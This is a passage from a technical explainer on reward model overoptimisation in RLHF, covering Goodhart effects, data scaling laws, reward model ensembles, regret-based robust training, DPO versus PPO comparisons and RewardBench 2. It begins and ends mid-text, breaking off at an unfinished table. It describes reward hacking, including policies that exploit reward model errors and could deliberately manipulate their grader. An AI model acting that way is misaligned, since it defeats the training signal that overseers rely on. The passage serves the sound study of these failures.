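If the error has a third of the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings three quarters of a point of gold reward. With noise of this kind, the fraction is always positive, so the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, however hard the policy optimises. The researchers proved that approximately the same holds for small errors that stay within a narrow range. Since the measured gold reward did fall, either the errors had some other distribution or another effect caused the fall.

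Overoptimisation can do serious damage when the reward errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. When a policy gives a small share of its output to a very rare response, its KL divergence from the original model grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. If the largest errors grow faster than that logarithm, the policy can earn a very high average reward from a few overrated responses while staying close to the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that some policies can then earn unlimited reward without being more useful than the original model, even with a KL penalty. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light tails, so heavy tails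 probably don't explain the 2022 curves, but they could be a danger with other sources of reward.

Gao and colleagues thought the *extremal* effect was mainly responsible. It comes from distribution shift, where a relationship that held in the training data breaks down outside it. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The error then depends on the response and grows in the direction the policy is moving. They attribute most of β to this effect, and the improvement in β with reward model size to better generalisation. The regressional effect appears as an α smaller than the slope of the proxy reward. If they are right, fresh labels help only with the extremal part, because the extra term in the formula for k rounds contains β and not α.

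The *causal* effect arises when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may reward length, and the policy can then add length without adding information. In these experiments, this effect would look much like noise. The *adversarial* effect requires a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. The researchers considered their models too weak for that and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. That concern has grown now that some policies reason about their grader.

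### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed one, in which the gain in gold reward grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, in nats.

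Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes some of the pool relevant, and p is the chance that any given response is relevant to a given prompt. It measures how much the acceptable answers to different prompts overlap, and so how far a comparison made for one prompt can help with another. Whatever reward model a developer fits to the data, the average gain is at most

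σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the two limits separately. A policy that ignores rewards gets the average reward of the pool. A standard inequality from information theory shows that moving K nats away from such a policy gains at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. Minimising this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The most the data could do is identify the best of those 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N). (The extra 1 in the formula covers the case where nothing relevant has been compared.)

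Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can get close to this bound. The developer uses the M comparisons to compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of the relevant responses, just large enough to use its KL budget, and returns the one ranked highest. When K and p√M are both large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. The same law holds with noisy labels, though it may take more comparisons to appear.

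The law implies steeply diminishing returns from collecting more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The bound also depends on overlap. With 300,000 comparisons, it is 5.2σ if every response is relevant to every prompt and 3.6σ if one in a thousand is. In practice, the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM), although nobody can determine p directly from a real dataset.

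Overoptimisation does not occur in this theory because the proof uses an ideal proxy. The proxy's score for each response is the best possible estimate given the data, so even the responses it scores highest are not overrated on average. Optimising past the limit therefore neither improves the responses nor makes them worse. The law describes what M comparisons could support, and the falling curves show how a real reward model can do worse.

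To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts. They fitted straight lines to these peaks against each of four functions of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for some of the settings. "Reweighting" means applying the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective to a fixed set of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt.

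| Proxy | Labels | Optimisation | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. For the smallest proxy the two fits are statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. √(log M) fits better for larger proxies, but each fit uses only ten reward models.

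The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the gain may therefore come from more varied prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The researchers used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer could not do. They also trained no policy. Both optimisation methods only selected from or reweighted responses that the starting model had produced, so it is still unknown whether the law holds for reinforcement learning.

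### Averaging several reward models

If an unlucky error in one reward model causes the trouble, combining several should help. Suppose an *ensemble* has J members whose errors have the same variance v and an average correlation ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of their average error:

v × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

Averaging five members with uncorrelated errors cuts the variance to a fifth of a single member's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging five members cuts it only to 60%, and adding more members cannot bring it below 50%.

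In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some versions, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

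With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with a single reward model. Using the lowest score in the ensemble or penalising disagreement between its members prevented overoptimisation, at least up to 12,500 samples. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when labels were noisy, because one member's large overestimate can still raise the average.

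With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty to stop it. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced gold reward, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. A KL penalty can therefore be useful even if, on its own, it only acts like early stopping. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, so there was little sign that larger ones would help more.

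*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study using human preference data, reached a less hopeful conclusion. The researchers pretrained the same language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Much of how a reward model ranked responses therefore depended on the random seed used in pretraining rather than on the preference labels.

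Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average, as measured by a larger reward model. An ensemble from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs reached 90%. Anthropic's split-data test probably understated overoptimisation because its two reward models shared the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that each of two such models overrates the responses the other scores highest.

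Even the more varied ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the posts. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which left fewer details to get wrong. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so penalising disagreement did not discourage them. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but may all extrapolate in the same direction on responses far from the training data. This is another case of the extremal effect, which is the one that makes the gold reward fall.

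Adding more members to the ensemble would not fix this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble grows, training on its average approaches the result of training on the members' shared scoring pattern. If that pattern is biased, the policy inherits the bias. Afrin and Shihab proved that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Adding any quantity that varies between responses to their true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, leaves all the scores unchanged, so the scores can't be used to tell which version is true. Finding a shared error takes outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that can check the answer. A single outside judge isn't quite enough, because random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error that all the members share. Two judges with independent errors would solve this.

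### Training for the worst case

*Robust optimisation* covers a range of possible errors instead of averaging over a few reward models. The standard version trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward function within a set distance of the learned one. This can make a policy too conservative, because the training accounts for errors that would hurt every policy equally.

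Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed minimising *regret* instead. Regret is the difference between the policy's reward under some possible reward function and the reward of the best policy for that function. For a single prompt, suppose an adversary can change the scores by a total of δ. The adversary causes the most regret by raising the score of one response that the reward model already scores highly but the policy seldom gives. The policy's best defence is to spread some of its probability over the responses scored just below the top one. When δ is small, the policy nearly always gives the highest-scoring response, and as δ grows, it approaches an even spread over all responses.

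The method adds a bonus to the reward of high-scoring responses that the policy rarely produces, and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged. The value of δ grows as the policy moves away from its reference, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable with distance. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, averaged over five runs, and the proxy reward and KL divergence at that point. Both rewards are gains over the starting policy.

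| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at peak | KL at peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The regret method beat GRPO by about 13%, while standard robust optimisation did much worse than no protection. Both ensembles also did worse than plain PPO, contrary to what Coste and colleagues had found. The two studies used different models and data. Wang and colleagues also trained without the explicit KL penalty that Coste and colleagues had needed to get the full benefit of ensembles with PPO.

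The method still relies on the reward model to rank responses roughly correctly. Wang and colleagues proved that it does at least as well as standard robust optimisation when the ranking is correct. In the earlier example with three responses, the reward model wrongly scored the invented answer 4, the sound one 2 and the vague one 0. With δ at 4, the regret method would give the invented answer 75% of the time and the sound one 25%. The expected true value would be −1.75, which is better than the −3 from always giving the invented answer but far below the 2 from always giving the sound one.

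The evidence so far comes from a policy with only half a billion parameters and a gold standard that is itself a modest reward model. The researchers never trained a policy on the gold scores, but they used them to choose a starting value for δ and to tune other settings. A developer without a gold model would have to get that information from people.

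## Direct preference optimisation: training without a separate reward model

Fresh labels, ensembles and robust training are all meant to protect a policy from errors in its reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more drastic remedy, DPO, which removes the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. This requires neither reinforcement learning nor generating responses from the policy during training. But the policy still has to generalise from the same small labelled sample, so DPO may only move the problem from the reward model into the policy.

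### Deriving the loss

The starting point is the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which the best policy is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) divided by the normalising sum Z. RLHF goes from a reward to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues went the other way, taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. In that difference the two β log Z terms cancel:

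r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

Substituting this into the usual reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen))), where r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The quantity r̂ is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for responses that have become more likely than under the reference policy and negative for those that have become less likely. When β is 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely has an implicit reward of 0.23.

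DPO trains the policy with the same loss used to train an ordinary reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's form of the reward can represent any reward function, apart from a constant for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. DPO and RLHF would arrive at the same policy if people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula and both methods had unlimited data and optimised perfectly.

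### One update on one pair

In the earlier example with three answers (one vague, one sound and one invented), suppose a judge prefers the sound answer to the vague one, and β is 0.5. Before training, the policy is the same as the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the sound answer is therefore 50%, and the loss is 0.69.

The update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its strength is β times the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit rewards, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If each response has its own adjustable weight and the learning rate is 2, the step multiplies the sound answer's weight by exp(0.5) and the vague answer's by exp(−0.5).

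| | Vague (rejected) | Sound (chosen) | Invented (not compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 |
| Weight after the step | 0.364 | 0.627 | 0.020 |
| Probability after | 0.360 | 0.620 | 0.020 |
| Implicit reward after | −0.26 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The gap between the two implicit rewards is now 0.5, so the predicted chance of the judge's choice is 62% and the loss is 0.47. The next update on this pair would be weaker, at 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

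The invented answer's probability hardly changed, but only because each response in the example has its own weight. In a real language model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so every update also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody has compared. The loss barely constrains those changes. Suppose training halved the new probabilities of the sound and vague answers, to 0.31 and 0.18, and gave the remaining 0.51 to the invented one. The ratio between the first two would be the same, so the loss would still be 0.47. Yet the invented answer, which no judge had seen, would have an implicit reward of 1.62.

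### What DPO gives up

An ordinary reward model's loss doesn't fix the scores of unseen responses either. But in RLHF, the policy then generates new responses and the algorithm calculates the KL penalty on them, so a policy that starts producing the invented answer incurs a penalty straight away. DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset. It also can't use prompts without labelled responses, which were the only kind InstructGPT used for PPO.

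Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that this makes DPO less safe in principle. They proved that the policies RLHF can produce are only some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. In their example, the data contain one preference pair, and the reference policy never gives a third response. A policy that gives the third response 90% of the time and the preferred response 10% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss. RLHF can't produce this policy, because it reweights the reference policy's probabilities, and the third response has a probability of zero.

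The proof requires that exact zero, but a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. So any policy that fits the pairs under DPO is also the RLHF solution for some reward model that fits them equally well. In practice, the outcome depends on which of these many solutions training finds. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that had not been compared from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses that had not been compared, but PPO with a KL penalty kept them rare.

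### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues asked in 2023 whether overoptimisation would appear in DPO, and some of the same researchers answered the question a year later in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the two summaries in a pair, while SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. For each method, they tried seven values of β to allow different amounts of drift, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

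For all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold reward, although a simple quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well.

The decline also began early. When β allowed a lot of drift, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The policy had not yet been trained on any pair twice, so memorising repeated pairs can't be the cause. The smallest model drifted furthest at the same settings and started to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

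Length explains part of this. The smaller models' implicit rewards followed response length more closely, perhaps because low-capacity models learn the simplest feature that separates good summaries from bad. Adding a length penalty changed the curve's shape, but the curve still turned down.

A developer would have trouble noticing the problem from the usual training metrics. Among policies of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs showed which policies wrote better summaries. A fall in the probability of the preferred responses was not a reliable warning either, because it is common in DPO and, in these experiments, quality improved at first as those probabilities fell.

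The researchers argued that overoptimisation happens because the loss does not constrain responses that were never compared. To show the effect in isolation, they trained a small network on one preference between two sequences of actions. With each of the three losses, the network moved a substantial share of its probability to sequences outside the pair. The study shows that overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model, but it had no matching PPO runs to show whether DPO overoptimises more or less than RLHF.

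### How well the implicit reward generalises

Because DPO gives every response an implicit reward, researchers can test a DPO policy as a reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these implicit reward models with ordinary, *explicit* ones. The two models in each pair started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons with the same loss, differing only in how they computed a score. The explicit model applies a final layer to its hidden state for the whole response, while the implicit model uses β times the log-ratio of probabilities.

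The researchers did this with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, training them on either the UltraFeedback chat data or mathematics. They tested two kinds of distribution shift. A *token-level shift* changes the wording but keeps the meaning or the task, such as when GPT-4.1 paraphrases the chat responses or translates them into French or Spanish. A *domain shift* changes the task. The table shows average accuracy on unseen pairs.

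| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

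The explicit models did much better with new wording, but the implicit models did about ten points better when the task changed from chat to mathematics and code. The researchers left the second result for future work to explain. Implicit rewards therefore do not always generalise worse. The wording result is probably more relevant to RLHF, since a policy in training mostly answers familiar kinds of prompt in new words.

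The difference was larger in a simpler experiment, where the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement and the preferred responses always expressed agreement, in one of four wordings. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

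Direct preference optimisation can raise a response's implicit reward only by making its exact tokens more likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so if "Yes" becomes more likely at a given position, alternatives such as "Sure" tend to become less likely, even though they mean the same. An explicit reward model computes its score from its hidden state, which is usually similar for responses with similar meanings, so training it on one wording usually shifts its scores for equivalent wordings in the same direction.

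Razin and colleagues derived this from the equations for a single training step, assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. For one-token responses, they proved that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens missing from its training data, however long it trains. That setting is very artificial, but they found the same pattern in experiments that updated every parameter and used full-length responses.

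Other researchers had suggested that implicit reward models do worse because their task is harder. Raising the reward of a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, yet they could not produce a single correct route. This is possible because an implicit reward measures only how much more likely an answer has become, and an answer can become thousands of times more likely and still be too rare to appear.

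This is good evidence against the rival explanation for ranking accuracy, but Razin and colleagues accepted that the difficulty of writing good answers might still explain differences between the policies that DPO and RLHF produce.

On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle varied preferences, a version of Tülu 3 8B trained with DPO scored 55.4 as an implicit reward model. A leading explicit reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 68.0. The two had different training data, which could account for much of the gap.

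### DPO and PPO on the same data

The first direct comparisons favoured DPO. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. DPO also did better on a toy task of writing positive film reviews, even when PPO received the true reward. Errors in a reward model can't explain that result, so PPO must have been optimising poorly.

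Xu and colleagues showed that PPO's performance depends heavily on the details of its setup. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts before PPO training, but only 18.0% after training with a basic version of PPO. With much larger batches, rescaled advantages and a reference policy that slowly followed the trained one, the share rose to 44.4%. Some of DPO's early wins may therefore have been over badly tuned versions of PPO.

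With those changes, PPO beat DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. The difference was much larger on the Safe RLHF data, where the models released with that dataset judged 99.5% of PPO's responses safe but only 55.4% of DPO's. The starting policy had been trained on text quite unlike the preference data. When the researchers trained it on safe responses from that data before running DPO, DPO's figure rose to 71.8%. DPO seems to need preference pairs that resemble the policy's own responses.

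On harder competition problems, DPO's policy wrote no correct programs, while PPO raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%. The reward came from running the programs on test cases, so PPO's advantage on this task did not come from a learned reward model.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the most careful comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from one 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, and trained it with each method on the same pairs from five datasets. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by a mean of only 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from one dataset of votes by visitors to a public chatbot site, on which DPO did unusually badly.

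The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with a fixed budget would usually gain more from better preference pairs than from switching to PPO.

More recent results on small models are even closer. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores of 4.70 for DPO and 4.94 for PPO with one 3-billion-parameter model, and 6.45 and 6.23 with another. In both cases, the lower-scoring method did worse than the model it started from. Preference training had so little effect that these tests could hardly have shown which method was better.

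PPO has its own failures. In experiments for *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), PPO was so sensitive to its reward model that the researchers trained three versions of the reward model, with one, two and three passes through the data. When a reward model overfitted, the KL penalty stopped working and the policy collapsed into repeating tokens that earned a high reward.

DPO remains popular mainly because it is cheap and easy to run. It needs no reward model, no value function and no slow generation of text during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, estimates that PPO costs four to eight times as much, and recommends PPO when the preference data cover too little of what the policy will have to do. *StatLLaMA* (2026) first tried GRPO on a small model for statistics, found it unstable, and switched to DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026) used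 about 21,000 pairs of recorded attempts to train an agent for long research tasks, because letting the agent attempt new tasks throughout training would have cost too much.

### Adding fresh responses

The DPO loss can also be used with preference data collected during training. In *online* DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on that pair before generating more.

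Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much this helps. The team, mostly at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and separately on chat, where an existing reward model chose the best and worst responses. In the offline version, all the responses came from the starting model. In the semi-online version shown here, they came from a copy of the policy refreshed every ten steps. Each task used the same source of labels in both versions, so the comparison isolates the value of fresh responses. The first chat column gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the second gives scores on a harder test, Arena-Hard.

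| Method | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO. Much of the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning therefore seems to be due to the source of the responses, and less to the loss. The semi-online results suggest that the responses needn't come from the very latest version of the model, so developers can generate them in large parallel batches. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes less compute, in which developers generate one batch of the model's own responses before training and mix it with existing pairs.

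However, new responses must be labelled, and in practice a reward model usually does this, so its weaknesses affect the policy again. In the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, responses grew longer during online training because the reward model favoured length, and the team had to correct for length when choosing which version of the policy to keep. Training on chat alone also cut the mathematics score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

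Xu and colleagues got a similar result when they ran DPO in rounds, using a learned reward model to label new responses each time. The share of safe responses rose to 99.9%, matching PPO, but the responses were much less helpful than PPO's. The quality of the model judging the responses also matters. In the experiments in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), online DPO did substantially worse when a small language model fine-tuned on preferences chose between responses than when a dedicated reward model of about the same size did.

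## Do accurate reward models train better policies?

Training a policy against every candidate reward model would take far too much compute, so developers usually choose a reward model by its held-out accuracy. This works only if more accurate reward models produce better policies. They generally do for best-of-n sampling, but the link is much weaker for reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about why.

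### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same responses. The most widely used has been *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model gets a point if it scores the better response higher. The two responses often differ in a small but checkable way, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact.

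The prompts in the original RewardBench came from tests that developers also use on finished language models, so a good score might partly reflect familiarity with those tests. In June 2025 some of the same researchers released a harder replacement, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). They took about 70% of its prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, collected with the users' consent, and checked that none of the prompts appeared in twenty common tests.

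The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. The last column gives the highest score in each domain among the leading models the paper lists.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Subtle factual errors | 87.2 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | A wrong answer | 89.8 |
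| Safety | 450 | Mishandling a request that may be harmful | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | A wrong answer where several are right | 90.6 |

In every domain except Ties, a reward model scores four responses and must give the only right one the highest score. Random guessing therefore gets 25%, compared with 50% on the older benchmark. Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

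Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original. According to the paper's introduction, they scored below 40% on precise instructions, but the paper's table, which seems to include later models, lists one at 66.3%. That model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, also has the highest average, 84.1%, ahead of Google's much more general Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%.

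Newer models do well on an easier version of the benchmark. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the items into pairs and left out Ties. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly in 93.4% of pairs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93.1%. To pick the best of four, a judge has to get three pairs right, so 93.4% on pairs corresponds to between 80% and 93% in the original format. That range includes Skywork's 84.1%, so these results don't show whether the newer models beat it.

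### Predicting best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested how well the benchmark predicts best-of-n results. They used a version of Tülu 3 8B with only supervised fine-tuning to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, then selected the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between benchmark scores and test results was 0.87. They chose a weak policy because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of response mattered less. The benchmark may therefore predict results less well for strong policies.

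Researchers used PPO to train the same starting policy against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poorly trained | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
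| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

A very inaccurate reward model produced a worse policy. In the top row, however, a gap of almost 19 points in benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy. Ivison and colleagues had also found that reward models with different accuracies gave similar results with PPO.

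The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best responses in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy when used in PPO. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.7, but it falls to about −0.7 without the three poorly trained ones. The most accurate models also differed from the policy in origin, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm.

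In the table's best-of-16 results, the Llama-based reward models scored responses from the same policy that PPO later trained. They evidently evaluated its initial responses well, so the later problem with PPO must have come from how training used their scores or from responses that appeared later in training.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. For PPO, this means training a new reward model, starting from a model in the same family as the policy and using prompts like those in the reinforcement learning. Their best recipe combined two preference datasets, and the combination beat either dataset alone on every starting model they compared. Some of their best reward models were trained for two passes through the data, although developers usually stop after one to avoid overfitting.

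The researchers didn't establish why a shared origin matters. They found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they started from, so a Llama-based reward model might pull a Tülu policy towards Llama's style. Both models descend from the same base version of Llama 3.1, so the size of the effect is surprising. The result comes from only three reward models and one policy, though it held when the researchers changed the KL coefficient.

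### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed what happens when those distances are small. They measured accuracy against a gold reward, on response pairs from any source, and defined *reward variance* as

reward variance = average of (r(y) − r̄)² over responses y from the current policy

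where r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses that the policy writes independently. Reward variance is low when the policy's likely responses all get similar scores, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Low variance slows training because the algorithm learns from differences between scores. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable weight, the logarithm of its relative probability. One step of reinforcement learning changes this weight by

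step size × π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

If every likely response scores close to r̄, all the changes are small. Unlikely responses may score very differently, but their changes are also small because π(y) is small. The objective is then nearly flat, so a small change to the policy in any direction hardly affects the average score.

Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary language models. The time needed to increase the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to both the gold reward and the score being optimised.

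In the earlier example with three responses, the vague answer has a reference probability of 0.60 and a true value of 0, the sound answer 0.38 and 2, and the invented answer 0.02 and −3. Suppose a "wide" reward model scores each answer at its true value, a "narrow" one gives a tenth of that value, and a "flawed" one scores the invented answer above the vague one. The table shows one step of size 1 without a KL penalty. Before the step, the expected true value is 0.70.

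| Reward model | Scores (vague, sound, invented) | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Sound answer after the step | True value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
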